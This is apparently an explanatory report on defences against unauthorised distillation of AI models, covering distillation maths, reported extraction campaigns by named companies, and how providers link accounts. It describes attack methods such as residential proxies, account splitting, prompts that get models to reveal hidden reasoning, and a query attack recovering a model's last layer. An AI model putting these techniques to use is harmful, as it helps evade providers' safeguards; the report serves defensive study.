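# Technical defences against unauthorised distillation of AI models: account monitoring, query detection and data poisoning

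## What distillation takes from a model and where a provider can interfere

Distillation means training one machine-learning model, the student, on the outputs of another, the teacher. Companies use it to turn a large, expensive model into a smaller one that does much of the same work for less money. It does not require the cooperation of the teacher's owner. Providers sell access to most of the strongest language models through an API, an interface that lets programs send requests and receive answers, and a customer can save those answers and train a student on them. Doing this without the provider's permission is unauthorised distillation, which companies also call illicit distillation, adversarial distillation or a distillation attack. The party that collects the answers is the extractor.

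Providers and academic researchers have developed technical defences against distillation. Some link accounts to a common operator or pick out suspicious queries. Others withhold part of the model's output, make the output less useful for training, or mark it so that the provider can later recognise a model trained on it. How well they can work depends on what passes from the teacher model to the student model.

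### How a student learns from a teacher

A language model writes one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time. At each position, it computes a probability for every token in its vocabulary and picks a token. In ordinary training, developers feed the model text written by people and adjust its parameters, the numbers that determine its behaviour, to make the token that came next in the text more probable. This adjustment reduces a quantity called the loss. Distillation uses the same procedure but replaces the human text with output from the teacher model.

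The richest thing a teacher can supply is its full set of probabilities. Hinton, Vinyals and Dean (2015), in *Distilling the Knowledge in a Neural Network*, argued that the probabilities of wrong answers carry much of what a model has learned. An image classifier may give a photograph of a BMW only a tiny chance of being a garbage truck, but that chance is still many times larger than the chance of its being a carrot. A bare label, "BMW", contains none of this. The student therefore minimises

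L(soft) = − Σₖ q(k | x) · log p(k | x)

where x is the input, k runs over the possible outputs, q is the teacher's probability and p the student's. The loss is lowest when p equals q.

If only three continuations of "The capital of Australia is" matter, the teacher might give Canberra a probability of 0.7, Sydney 0.2 and Melbourne 0.1, while the student gives them 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2. With natural logarithms, the loss is −(0.7 ln 0.5 + 0.2 ln 0.3 + 0.1 ln 0.2), or about 0.887. A student that matched the teacher perfectly would still have a loss of 0.802, because the teacher spreads its probability over several continuations, so training can remove only the difference of 0.085. Training raises the student's score for Canberra and lowers the other two, each in proportion to the gap between the teacher's probability and the student's.

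When a teacher is confident, its small probabilities barely affect the sum. Hinton and his co-authors dealt with this by dividing the model's raw scores by a number T, the temperature, before converting them into probabilities. At T = 2, probabilities of 0.90, 0.09 and 0.01 become roughly 0.70, 0.22 and 0.07. In their test on handwritten digits, a large network made 67 errors and a smaller one, trained in the usual way, made 146. The smaller network made only 74 when it also learned to match the large one's probabilities at a temperature of 20. They then removed every example of the digit 3 from the student's training data. After they corrected a single parameter, the student still recognised 98.6% of the 3s in the test. A student trained on full probabilities can therefore learn a skill that is absent from its training examples, at least in a small classifier.

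Extractors usually get less than this. A text-only API returns the tokens the teacher picked and none of the probabilities behind them. Kim and Rush (2016), in *Sequence-Level Knowledge Distillation*, worked out this case for machine translation. The ideal loss would weigh every possible output sentence by the teacher's probability for it, and there are far too many sentences for that. They replaced the whole distribution with one sentence ŷ that the teacher had generated, which leaves

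L(text) = − log p(ŷ | s) = − Σⱼ log p(ŷⱼ | s, ŷ₁ … ŷⱼ₋₁)

where s is the input and ŷⱼ the sentence's j-th token. Suppose the teacher answers "Canberra" followed by a full stop, and the student gives these tokens probabilities of 0.5 and 0.8. The loss is −ln(0.5 × 0.8), about 0.916. Training now pushes Canberra towards certainty and everything else towards zero, and the student learns nothing about how the teacher ranked Sydney against Melbourne.

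*KD4MT* (2026), a survey of distillation in machine translation, gives the usual names for the two forms, "soft" and "hard" distillation. In Kim and Rush's experiments, the hard form did better than the word-by-word soft form on English to German and about as well on Thai to English, although the single translation used for each sentence typically accounted for only one or two per cent of the teacher's total probability. An extractor can also recover the missing information by repeating a query. If the provider samples from the teacher's unmodified probabilities, then asking the Australian question many times yields Canberra in about 70% of answers, Sydney in 20% and Melbourne in 10%, and the average loss on the first word approaches the same 0.887 as before. An extractor can therefore still obtain the information when the provider withholds probabilities, but it needs more queries.

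### What an API returns

The basic material an extractor takes is the teacher model's final text, which is enough to train a useful student. *DistillGuard* (Jiang, 2026), a test of several defences, cites Stanford's Alpaca project, which trained a seven-billion-parameter model on 52,000 instructions and answers from OpenAI's GPT-3.5 and obtained a comparable ability to follow instructions. Extractors can also use the teacher to write new problems, or to remove errors and duplicates from data they already hold. The *Issue Brief* (2026) from the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body of AI developers, describes a further technique in which extractors give the teacher and student the same prompts and train a third model to tell their answers apart. They then train the student until the third model can no longer do so.

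Some APIs also return token probabilities, which allow soft distillation directly. These were widely available in the early years, but many providers have since restricted them because of the risk of extraction (Libon, Peetathawatchai and colleagues, 2026, *What Does It Mean to Break a Distillation Defense?*).

Reasoning traces, the intermediate text a model writes before its answer, let a student model imitate how the teacher breaks a problem into steps. Providers now guard them more closely than any other output. Tool calls are structured requests a model sends to other programs, for example to search the web, edit a file or run a test. The sequence of calls records how the teacher carried out a longer task from start to finish, so a student trained on such records learns to complete tasks as well as answer questions about them.

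A teacher model can also help by grading a student model's work. In reinforcement learning, a model attempts problems and receives a score, or reward, for each attempt, and a stronger model can supply these scores. The Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, explains in *Adversarial Distillation* (2026) why a stronger model is useful here. Checking that 1 + 2 = 3 takes no great ability, but judging whether someone has moved an entire codebase to another programming language with every feature intact takes a very capable model. Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) reports grading requests that used its Claude models as a source of reward. Defences that alter a model's text are hard to apply to grades. They can make harmless changes in many parts of a long explanation, but a score of seven out of ten leaves almost no room for such changes,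 and altering the score itself makes it wrong.

Some APIs have allowed "prefill", where the customer writes the opening words of the model's answer and the model has to continue from them. Libon and colleagues list prefill among the features that can determine whether a defence works. Anthropic removed it starting with Claude Opus 4.6 and Sonnet 4.6.

### Copying behaviour and copying parameters

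Distillation produces a new model, often of a different size and design, that behaves similarly to the teacher on the tasks the extractor chose to cover. It bypasses the security around the teacher's parameters, or weights, because the extractor doesn't need to obtain them. Someone who steals the weights, by breaking into a company's servers or with an insider's help, has the teacher itself and can run it unchanged.

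Queries can sometimes reveal a model's parameters. In *Stealing Part of a Production Language Model*, Carlini, Paleka and colleagues (2024) recovered the last layer of two OpenAI models, ada and babbage, for under $20. A language model's last step multiplies an internal list of h numbers by a fixed matrix to get one score for each token in the vocabulary. The vocabulary is much larger than h (32,000 tokens against 4,096 in one Llama model), so the lists of scores vary in only h independent directions, however many an attacker collects. An attacker with slightly more than h lists can find h by counting these directions. A standard matrix decomposition of the same data then gives the last layer, up to an unknown linear transformation. The APIs of the time returned only the top few probabilities, but they also let customers adjust the scores of chosen tokens, and the team combined the two to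 rebuild the full lists.

OpenAI and Google changed their APIs after Carlini's team notified them. This kind of fix is possible because the attack relies on unusual numerical outputs that most customers don't need. Both this attack and distillation are forms of model extraction. Researchers distinguish two aims of extraction: fidelity, where the copy should agree with the original on every input, and accuracy, where it only has to perform as well on some set of tasks. A company that wants a good coding model needs only accuracy, and the original model's ordinary text output is enough for that.

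### Permitted and unpermitted use

Most distillation is uncontroversial. Anthropic acknowledges that leading laboratories routinely distil their own models into smaller, cheaper versions. CNAS notes that Black Forest Labs distilled its premium image generator into smaller models and released their weights, and that OpenAI has sold customers tools for making custom models this way. The Allen Institute for AI used distillation in building its open model Olmo 3. Small distilled models can run on a phone and respond faster.

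Unauthorised distillation differs from other distillation in that the provider hasn't permitted it. *China taps US AI models to train home-grown rivals as chip curbs bite*, a Reuters report in The Straits Times, describes distillation as legal and common. OpenAI's terms, however, restrict the use of its output to develop competing models, with some exceptions, and Anthropic's restrict training competing systems without its consent. American officials have warned that collection on an industrial scale may amount to theft of intellectual property, while Chinese officials have defended distillation as a standard technique. According to one of the report's sources, Chinese developers have asked their regulator where ordinary use of a foreign model ends and organised collection begins. CNAS uses "adversarial distillation" only for extraction that benefits a foreign adversary, but a defence built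 into an API works the same way on a domestic competitor.

A provider's contract may distinguish customers from people extracting the model, but Jiang argues that whatever makes an output useful to customers also makes it useful for training. In one of Jiang's tests, a second model rewrote every answer as freely as it could while keeping it correct. A student trained on the rewritten answers scored 69.4% on a set of competition mathematics problems, against 67.8% for one trained on the originals. Jiang presents this as an observation about one teacher and one student from the same family of models, not as proof that every rewriting that keeps answers useful to customers must fail to prevent distillation.

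A provider also learns little from looking at a single query. In Anthropic's example of a prompt from an extraction campaign, the model is asked to act as an expert data analyst and support its findings with complete reasoning, which many real analysts might request. The dilemma is most severe for a single answer, however. Extractors need thousands of answers, far more than a customer usually does, and they want the reasoning, while many customers are content with the result. Most of the defences are designed to exploit one of these differences.

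### One request, from sign-up to answer

Suppose an extractor wants a hundred thousand worked solutions to programming problems and opens an account to collect them. The provider can see the account's email address, means of payment and network address. It can compare these details with those of other accounts, demand proof of identity, or refuse service in some countries. The provider may see much less if the extractor goes through a cloud company. A request to Claude through Amazon's Bedrock service goes to Amazon, which promises customers that it does not share their inputs and outputs with the model's developer.

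The provider can next interfere when a query arrives. Before the model runs, a detector can examine the query's text and the earlier queries around it, and the provider can refuse the request, slow the account down or treat its answers differently. *Do Defenses Against LLM Extraction Work Across Attacks?* (Liu, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) compares ten defences under common conditions and points out that acting this early is limited because the detector has only the queries and no information about how anyone will use the answers.

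The model then works on the problem, and the provider decides whether to return all of the reasoning, a summary, or none. Finally, the provider can alter the answer itself. It can change the choice of tokens as the model writes, rewrite the finished text, insert false material, or add a watermark, a statistical pattern that a test can later find.

Once the extractor has collected the answers, the provider can't control what happens to them. The extractor can discard bad answers, paraphrase good ones, or translate them into another language and back to try to remove a watermark, and then train the student. If the provider later gains access to a model it suspects is a copy, it can test for traces of the watermark. It can also ask the suspected copy a set of diagnostic questions and check whether the answers match those of the provider's model more closely than unrelated models' answers do.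 The copying has already happened by then, so a positive result can only support an accusation.

### Measuring a defence

These interventions have different aims, and Liu and colleagues decline to merge them into a single score. Three quantities nevertheless allow comparison.

*Harm to the student* is the loss of ability that a defence causes in a model trained on the protected outputs. Jiang divides the score of a student trained under the defence by the score of one trained without it. When the defence removed all reasoning from the answers, the student's score in mathematics fell from 67.8% to 31.4%, a ratio of 0.46, so the harm is 54%. This ratio ignores what the student could do before distillation. If a student started at 60% and would reach 68% by distillation, a defence that wiped out the entire gain would still show a ratio of 0.88, or 12% harm. The share of the gain that a defence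 removes is more informative when a study reports the starting score.

*Cost to honest users* is the corresponding loss for customers, which Jiang computes as one minus the ratio of the teacher's score with the defence to its score without it. Removing the reasoning cut the teacher's score in mathematics from 78.4% to 12.6%, a loss of 84%. The filter should have left the final answer in place, but it probably removed many answers along with the reasoning. If so, the figure reflects this implementation more than the effect of hiding reasoning in general. Defences that act on accounts or queries harm honest users through wrongful refusals and bans, so the relevant measure for them is the false positive rate, the share of legitimate requests or users that a detector flags.

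*Cost to the extractor* is the resources an extractor needs to train a student model of a given quality despite the defence. Libon and colleagues split it into a query budget, the total number of calls to the API, and a data budget, the number of distinct prompts available. An extractor with 5,000 good prompts and money for 20,000 calls can send each prompt four times and keep the best reply. Libon and colleagues treat all computing on the extractor's own machines as free because the provider has no control over it. Real extractors also pay for accounts, for intermediaries and for checking what they have collected.

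A figure for how much a defence harms the student model means little without knowing what resources the extractor was allowed. Researchers have mostly tested answer-altering defences against an extractor who asks each question once and trains on the answers as received. When Libon's team merely deleted the repetitive passages that one such defence had left in the answers, the student's accuracy rose well above the published figure, with no additional queries.

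## The extraction campaigns that providers have reported

Most public information about large-scale unauthorised distillation comes from three American companies, OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, each describing what it found in its own traffic. According to Taipei Times (2026), OpenAI began raising the matter privately soon after the Chinese company DeepSeek released its R1 model in early 2025. In February 2026, all three companies made accusations within eleven days.

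OpenAI sent a memo on 12 February to the US House committee on strategic competition with the Chinese Communist Party. Computer Weekly's *US artificial intelligence developers accuse Chinese firms of stealing their data* reproduces long passages of it. On the same day, Google Threat Intelligence Group's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (2026) described a campaign against Google's Gemini models. Anthropic published its first figures on 23 February and wrote to two US senators on 10 June. Euronext, a stock-exchange operator, carried the letter's main figures on its news page, and The Next Web's *Anthropic accuses Alibaba of running the largest distillation campaign yet against Claude* gives the capabilities involved.

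Two further disclosures came in September. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) covers seven Chinese companies. OpenAI's *Disrupting a coordinated model-distillation campaign* covers activity in July, and Tom's Hardware gives the figures for that activity in *OpenAI says actors linked to China-based Moonshot AI spearheaded a campaign*.

| Reported by, in 2026 | Named | Period | Exchanges | Accounts | Main target |
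|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, 12 February (memo in Computer Weekly) | DeepSeek | No dates reported | No count reported | No count reported | Outputs for training, including reasoning |
| Google Threat Intelligence Group, 12 February | No company | Not given | Over 100,000 prompts | Not given | Reasoning in languages other than English |
| Anthropic, 23 February | DeepSeek | Not given | Over 150,000 | About 24,000 across this and the next two rows | Reasoning, grading |
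| Anthropic, 23 February | Moonshot | Not given | Over 3.4 million | Hundreds | Tool use, coding, computer use, vision |
| Anthropic, 23 February | MiniMax | Not given | Over 13 million | No separate figure | Coding, tool use |
| Anthropic, 10 June (letter in Euronext) | Alibaba | 22 April to 5 June | Over 28.8 million | Almost 25,000 | Software engineering, agentic reasoning |
| Anthropic, September | Alibaba | May to July | Over 151 million | Nearly 5,000 in one of two main pools | Reasoning traces on coding and long tasks |
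| Anthropic, September | Moonshot | May to July | Over 23 million | 5,380 in one ten-day period | Reasoning traces |
| Anthropic, September | DeepSeek | 14 days in July | Over 12.1 million | Not given | Reasoning traces |
| Anthropic, September | Zhipu (Z.ai) | 17 days in June and July | Over 3.4 million | 273 in one ten-day period | Reasoning traces, cybersecurity |
| Anthropic, September | Xiaomi | 20 days in March and April | Over 400,000 | More than 1,500 | Coding sessions, grading |
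| Anthropic, September | SenseTime, MiniMax | Not given | Not given | Not given | Other users' exchanges with Claude |
| OpenAI, 30 September (figures in Tom's Hardware) | People associated with Moonshot, for a core cluster | 24 and 25 July | 16,000 requests | Over 4,000 users | Hidden reasoning |

OpenAI's February memo to the committee describes conduct more than quantity. In the passages that The News printed from a Reuters report, OpenAI said that people using accounts associated with DeepSeek employees had developed ways around its access restrictions, using third-party routers that hide where a request comes from. It also said that DeepSeek employees had written code to collect outputs automatically for distillation. According to OpenAI, Chinese developers had moved from copying reasoning traces to longer procedures that combine synthetic data, large-scale cleaning and reinforcement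 learning.

Google's case involved an instruction that Gemini's "thinking content" must be in the same language as the user's input. Google inferred from the breadth of the questions that someone wanted to reproduce Gemini's reasoning in other languages. It did not name a company or country, and attributed extraction attempts in general to researchers and private companies around the world. But in written testimony to the same House committee in April, the policy analyst Yusuf Mahmood listed Google among the companies that had accused Chinese firms of distillation attacks, citing Google's report.

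MiniMax accounts for about four fifths of the total in Anthropic's February figures. Anthropic found MiniMax's campaign while it was still running. When Anthropic released a new Claude model, MiniMax moved nearly half its traffic to it within 24 hours. DeepSeek's share was much smaller and included requests for "censorship-safe" alternatives to questions about dissidents and party leaders. Anthropic thinks DeepSeek probably wanted these to train its own models to steer conversations away from those subjects.

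### The two figures for Alibaba

In its June letter, Anthropic attributed 28.8 million exchanges to operators affiliated with Alibaba and its Qwen laboratory, and called this "the largest known distillation attack on Anthropic to date" (quoted in Quartz, 2026). In its September report, Anthropic gave a figure of 151 million but did not refer to the letter or explain the increase.

The two counts cover different periods, which overlap from the start of May to 5 June. The letter's count averages about 640,000 exchanges a day over 45 days. Even if all of those exchanges took place in May or later, at least 122 million would remain for the 56 days from 6 June to the end of July, or about 2.2 million a day. Anthropic put Alibaba's peak at nearly 3 million a day. The two counts can therefore both be right only if traffic roughly tripled after the period in the letter and then stayed fairly close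 to its peak for eight weeks.

Anthropic may instead have linked more accounts to Alibaba after June, in which case the June figure would have undercounted the same activity. The account numbers give some reason to think that the two counts were not alike. The letter gives a total of almost 25,000 accounts, while the September report describes two main pools, the first of nearly 5,000 accounts, and gives no total. Some of the accounts Alibaba used also carried requests from DeepSeek and Xiaomi, and Anthropic did not explain how it divided this traffic between the companies. It is not clear from the published figures which explanation is correct. In either case, adding the two figures to reach 180 million would count the overlapping weeks twice.

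### What the counts measure

Not every exchange with Claude becomes a training example. Anthropic attributed more than 3 million exchanges over ten days in June to Zhipu and said that Zhipu used most of them to clean material it had already collected; 770,609 passed through a program for tidying extracted reasoning. Xiaomi used Claude partly to rebuild the software environments in which its users' coding sessions had taken place, and partly to judge answers. Moonshot forwarded its own customers' requests to Claude and, according to Anthropic, saved "at least a portion" of the resulting exchanges. Alibaba also used Claude as an ordinary research assistant, for instance to work on model architecture, and Anthropic did not specify whether the 151 million includes that work.

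Coding agents raise the number of exchanges further because they typically call the API again after each step, such as editing a file or running a test. One completed task may take dozens of exchanges, so a hundred million exchanges could contain only a few million tasks.

The campaigns may still have done harm. Stanford trained Alpaca on only 52,000 examples, about 0.03% of the number of exchanges attributed to Alibaba. Copying advanced coding ability presumably takes more, but an extractor could discard nearly everything it collected and still have a large training set. Anthropic reported that in its own research, distillation produced significant gains with fewer exchanges than these campaigns collected, but it gave no details of the experiments.

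The totals are also a poor guide to which company extracted fastest, because they cover periods of different lengths. Moonshot's 23 million exchanges over three months average about 250,000 a day, whereas DeepSeek's 12.1 million in two weeks average about 860,000. No one can calculate how quickly DeepSeek's activity grew after February, because Anthropic gave no dates for the earlier campaign and may have become better at detecting such traffic since then.

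OpenAI's much smaller figure of 16,000 counts only requests that matched one pattern for extracting hidden reasoning on two days in July, an average of about four from each user. A wider search found related prompts from more than 15,000 users, according to The Tribune's *OpenAI says it disrupted large-scale effort to copy its AI model capabilities*. Anthropic's totals include everything it attributed to a company's campaign over weeks or months. Comparing 16,000 with 151 million is therefore almost useless for judging which provider lost more.

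Many of these requests may have failed. OpenAI described its 16,000 as "not necessarily successful" and, as Tom's Hardware points out, published no success rate. Google claimed to have recognised the Gemini campaign in real time and protected the model's internal reasoning. If so, the extractor may have obtained little of what it wanted from 100,000 prompts. But failed attempts can still help an extractor. Anthropic described one laboratory that sent over 12,000 test requests, each with a different technique for drawing out Claude's reasoning. Claude rejected the vast majority, and the laboratory then built a larger campaign on the few techniques that had worked.

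The record is weakest on how much the extractors gained. Anthropic stated that Alibaba distilled Claude's capabilities into Qwen 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7, but it published no estimate of how good those models would have been without distillation. Such an estimate would require knowledge of Alibaba's training data, which an API provider doesn't normally have. EconoTimes' *U.S. Agencies Accuse Six Chinese AI Firms of Model Distillation* (2026) notes that the disclosures also don't measure how much China's AI sector as a whole owes to distillation.

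### How far others can check the claims

Anthropic attributed the campaigns against its models to particular companies with "high confidence", based on network addresses, request metadata and similar evidence. In February it said that in some cases other companies had seen the same actors on their own platforms. It has not released the underlying logs, so outsiders cannot reproduce the attribution or check the number of exchanges.

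Some evidence corroborates the reported methods. Anthropic and OpenAI both described operators who took a model's encrypted reasoning from one conversation and got a model in another conversation to write it out, and both linked this to Moonshot. Independent security researchers had separately reported related weaknesses to OpenAI, which confirmed that the attacks they found were real. These reports make it likely that extractors used the technique, but they are weaker evidence of who the extractors were. OpenAI was unsure whether all the operators it saw belonged to a single actor. It attributed only a core cluster to "individuals associated with Moonshot AI", without saying that the company directed them.

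On 8 September the US National Security Agency, the FBI and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency published a joint advisory naming DeepSeek, Moonshot, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.ai. MeriTalk reported that the agencies accused the companies of extracting billions of tokens from Claude, GPT, Gemini and Grok, in millions of interactions since at least late 2024. According to The Next Web's *US intelligence advisory names six Chinese AI firms*, the advisory describes which models each company targeted and how the companies disguised their requests.

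Unlike Anthropic's list, the agencies' list includes StepFun and omits Xiaomi and SenseTime. It may be based on separate intelligence, but Anthropic and OpenAI both pass their findings to the authorities, so some of the evidence could be the same. The phrase "millions of interactions" is too vague to confirm a figure such as 151 million.

Some later allegations are supported by even less evidence. In October, The Information reported that DeepSeek and Moonshot had relied heavily on outputs from OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra to train their newest models. IBTimes UK's *DeepSeek and Moonshot AI Accused of Copying GPT-6 Astra Capabilities* notes that the claim rests largely on anonymous sources, with no published server logs, account records or training data. Similar answers from two models would not prove the claim either.

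### Denials and the accusers' interests

In July, Moonshot denied that it had used distillation to create its Kimi K3 model. Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, said at the time that it was "too early" to tell whether Moonshot had distilled OpenAI's models. Moonshot's denial came before both September reports and concerned the origin of one model, so it does not cover the later allegation that the company collected Claude's reasoning through thousands of accounts.

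DeepSeek and its parent company, High-Flyer, did not immediately respond when Reuters asked about OpenAI's memo. Alibaba did not immediately comment on the June letter. It had still not answered the Global Times, a Chinese state-run newspaper, when the newspaper published *Anthropic's 'distillation' claims against Chinese firm lack substance* (Chen and Zhang, 2026) on 25 June.

The Chinese government has rejected the accusations. In April, Axios' *U.S. accuses China of "industrial-scale" campaigns to steal AI secrets* (2026) covered a White House memo on the subject, and PC Gamer reported that the Chinese embassy called the claims "pure slander". China's commerce ministry responded to the September advisory a day after its release. Chen and Li (2026), in *China dismisses US AI distillation claims, vows countermeasures*, quote a spokesperson who called the allegations groundless, described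 distillation as a neutral technique that American companies also use, and threatened countermeasures if Washington acted against Chinese firms. A general defence of distillation does not address Anthropic's complaint, which is about false identities, stolen payment cards and use without permission.

Tian Feng, a Chinese expert whom Chen and Zhang interviewed, accused Anthropic of trying to "kick away the ladder" from competitors. He is not a disinterested critic, because he once headed a research institute at SenseTime, which Anthropic accused three months later.

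Critics outside China have pointed to how the American companies obtained their own training data. Computer Weekly notes that Anthropic agreed in September 2025 to pay $1.5 billion to settle a class action over more than seven million pirated books, and that OpenAI faces twelve copyright cases in New York. Anthropic told the US Copyright Office in 2023 that training on copyrighted works was fair use, partly because it did not prevent the sale of the originals. A distiller might make a similar argument about Claude's answers. Anthropic could reply that a copied model competes directly with Claude and that the extractors broke a contract to build it, although authors also object that AI models compete with their work. Computer Weekly asked Anthropic, OpenAI and Google how the Chinese companies' conduct differed from their own, but had received no answer by publication. The criticism damages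 the companies' moral case but has no bearing on whether the exchanges took place.

The companies' political and commercial interests matter more for the reliability of the record, since they could influence what the companies publish and how they describe it. Anthropic has long supported restrictions on the export of advanced chips to China, and in February it argued that the campaigns strengthened the case for these restrictions. It sent the June letter to the leaders of the Senate Banking Committee before a hearing on AI. Osmonbekov (2026), writing in Fortune, observed that Anthropic was asking for government help while existing export controls did not cover unauthorised distillation. Google has a simpler interest, which is protecting its reputation. Ars Technica's *Attackers prompted Gemini over 100,000 times while trying to clone it* (2026) described Google's report as a self-assessment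 that "frames the company as the victim and the hero".

Providers also have reasons to understate extraction. Those that depend on investors may not want to reveal how easily competitors can copy their products, and extractors can be paying customers. According to CNN Chile's *Anthropic acusa a empresas chinas de copiar su inteligencia artificial*, Anthropic said in October that it had turned away significant revenue and trillions of tokens of paid traffic from distillers. It also claimed that new defences had cut extraction by 90% to 99%. Anthropic measured this reduction itself, and the figure would omit any extraction it failed to recognise.

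## Tracing many accounts to one operator: IP addresses, payments and identity checks

An extractor who spreads requests over thousands of accounts leaves little evidence in any one of them. To stop the campaign, the provider has to work out which accounts are run by the same operator. It usually starts with the IP address each request comes from.

### What an IP address reveals

An IP address is the number a server sends its reply to. Public registries record which organisation holds each block of addresses, so a provider can usually tell a cloud company's data centre from a university, a mobile carrier or a home broadband network. Commercial databases also estimate the address's location, fairly reliably for the country but much less so for the city. The provider can also search its own records for other accounts that used the same address.

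An IP address identifies a connection, which many people may share. Mobile carriers often put hundreds of customers behind one public address because IPv4 addresses, the older and still common type, are scarce. Offices and universities do the same, and a broadband company may give one household's address to another the next month.

Anthropic does not sell access to Claude in China, and the simplest way to enforce this is to refuse requests from Chinese IP addresses. Extractors avoid such a block with a proxy, a machine elsewhere that forwards their requests under its own address. A provider can recognise when an address belongs to a data centre, but this helps little with an API, because ordinary business customers also send requests from rented servers. Residential proxies are harder still to recognise because they forward traffic through devices in people's homes, sometimes without the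 owners' knowledge. A request from China can then appear to come from a broadband subscriber in Osaka. If the provider blocks that address, the extractor moves to another within seconds, and the household loses access to the service.

Anthropic found that the first of Alibaba's two main pools of accounts used residential proxies. Most of the accounts through which Moonshot relayed its customers' requests appeared to be in Singapore and Japan. Blocking either country entirely would cut off many of Anthropic's legitimate customers.

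Some of the rules that providers want to enforce also depend on who owns a company, which an IP address doesn't reveal. In September 2025, Anthropic barred companies that Chinese entities control or mostly own, wherever those companies operate, according to Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic blocks Chinese-controlled firms from Claude AI*. Company records may not reveal the owner either. Anthropic later accused MiniMax of collecting exchanges through a shell company with no visible connection to its parent.

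### Joining accounts into a cluster

Anthropic and OpenAI have named some of the signals they use to link accounts, but not how they combine them. The general procedure is familiar from payment fraud detection. The provider first collects each account's IP addresses, payment cards, email address, sign-up time, hours of activity, and client metadata (details about the program sending the requests, such as its version and language settings). It then groups accounts that share signals and scores each group for signs of abuse. If the score is high enough, it tries to identify the operator and bans the whole group.

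Suppose a provider reviews any account that makes more than 2,000 exchanges a day. An extractor runs these six:

| Account | Exchanges a day | Payment card | IP address | Active hours |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 850 | Card 1 | Address 1 | 00:00–04:00 |
| B | 850 | Card 1 | Address 2 | 04:00–08:00 |
| C | 850 | Card 2 | Address 2 | 08:00–12:00 |
| D | 850 | Card 2 | Address 3 | 12:00–16:00 |
| E | 850 | Card 3 | Address 3 | 16:00–20:00 |
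| F | 850 | Card 3 | Address 4 | 20:00–24:00 |

Each account's usage looks like that of a programmer who runs a coding agent for half a working day, and none comes near the threshold. But A and B share a card, B and C share an address, and so on down the table. A provider that links any two accounts that share a card or address puts all six in one cluster, even though A and F share neither.

The cluster makes 5,100 exchanges a day and never stops. If six unrelated customers each picked one of the six shifts at random, the chance that they would cover the whole day without overlapping is 6!/6⁶, or about 1.5%. This pattern alone isn't enough for a ban, because a provider that examines thousands of clusters will find many such coincidences. The evidence is much stronger if all six accounts signed up within two days with temporary addresses from the same disposable-email service and send their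 requests from the same modified program.

Anthropic described something similar in DeepSeek's traffic. Accounts with shared payment methods sent identical patterns of requests at coordinated times, which suggested that DeepSeek was spreading its requests across them to increase throughput and avoid detection.

A more careful operator gives every account its own card and address. Alibaba's first pool used disposable email addresses and virtual cards, whose numbers a bank or payment company can issue in bulk. The provider then has to rely on timing and client metadata, which are weaker evidence but awkward to vary when one program controls all the accounts. In the February case, Moonshot made its accounts harder to link by using several account types and several ways of reaching Claude.

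### Identifying the operator

Linking six accounts to each other doesn't show who runs them. Anthropic used request metadata to trace some of the DeepSeek accounts to specific researchers. In Moonshot's case, the metadata matched the public profiles of senior staff. For MiniMax, Anthropic also compared the timing of the traffic with the company's published product plans. Timing is the weakest of these kinds of evidence, since several companies may be preparing models in the same months. Metadata that points to a named employee is much stronger, unless someone has forged it.

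Proxy networks, services that pass many customers' requests through a shared stock of accounts and addresses, complicate attribution further. In a case involving virus research, Anthropic investigated an account opened with a randomly generated email address shortly before it was used. The operator had logged in through proxies that a previously banned group of accounts had also used. This link revealed that the account belonged to a reseller and served more than a dozen unrelated customers. One had written a grant application, and anyone who treated the account as a single user would have attributed that customer's work to all the others.

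A provider can ban accounts for using false identities without knowing which company is behind them. Anthropic still tries to attribute suspicious activity to an organisation so that it can act against all the accounts it has linked to that organisation, because operators quickly replace accounts that are banned one at a time. Banning accounts individually also lets an operator compare the banned accounts with those still active and learn how the banned ones were detected.

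A cluster ban covers only the accounts that the provider has linked. When Anthropic banned Alibaba's first pool, Alibaba moved its traffic to the second. In July, OpenAI widened its search to include prompts related to the pattern it had first noticed. It then banned or restricted fraudulent accounts and tightened its sign-up controls, as The Tribune reported.

### How linking goes wrong

The 300 students in a university course might all share one public IP address, open accounts in the first week of term, use a program their lecturer gave them, and work on the same assignment the evening before it is due. If each makes 40 exchanges that day, the class makes 12,000, more than twice as many as the extractor's six accounts. A system that groups accounts by IP address and looks for high volume would ban the class before the extractor.

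The other signals make the error worse. The students' sign-up dates, software and hours all match because they are taking the same course, but a scoring system that treats these matches as independent evidence will wrongly rate it very likely that one operator controls the accounts. One remedy is to give an address less weight the more accounts use it. Address 2 in the table served only two accounts and would keep nearly all its weight, while the university's address would count for almost nothing. But extractors can exploit this rule by sending their traffic through crowded addresses, such as those of mobile carriers.

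Eight developers in an office who share an IP address and a company card belong to one organisation, so the provider is right to link their accounts but would be wrong to treat their shared use as abuse. The score therefore has to include evidence in the customer's favour, such as a long payment history, overlapping working hours and quiet weekends.

Residential proxies can also lead a provider to link unrelated people to an extractor. If a device in a Claude subscriber's home forwards the extractor's requests, the subscriber's account and the extractor's share an address that hardly anyone else uses. A rule that joins accounts on a single shared signal would then add the subscriber to the extractor's cluster, together with any colleagues who share the subscriber's work address. Requiring two kinds of link would prevent this. The extractor's six accounts would still be joined, because each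 shares the modified program as well as a card or address with the next. The students' accounts would also be joined unless the provider discounted their crowded address.

An account can be correctly linked to an extraction operation even though its owner is innocent. Anthropic reports that proxy services use API keys, the secret codes that identify a paying customer's programs, stolen from legitimate companies. Cancelling and replacing the stolen key would shut out the extractor and let the customer keep access, whereas banning the account would punish the victim of the theft.

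### Why limits on each account are weak

A provider can also cap each account's requests without knowing who owns it. At its peak, Alibaba's campaign made nearly 3 million exchanges a day through more than 3,500 accounts. That is about 860 per account, which a programmer using a coding agent could plausibly reach. In one ten-day period, Moonshot relayed almost 300,000 requests through its 5,380 accounts, an average of fewer than six a day per account. The users in OpenAI's July case averaged even fewer.

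An extractor who wants N exchanges a day under a daily limit of L per account needs N/L accounts. A limit of 100 would have forced Alibaba to run 30,000 accounts at its peak, but would not have affected Moonshot's relay, assuming it spread its requests evenly. If each task took 40 exchanges, the same limit would interrupt an honest programmer during the third task. Limits low enough to stop a well-distributed campaign would make the product useless for the work many customers buy it for.

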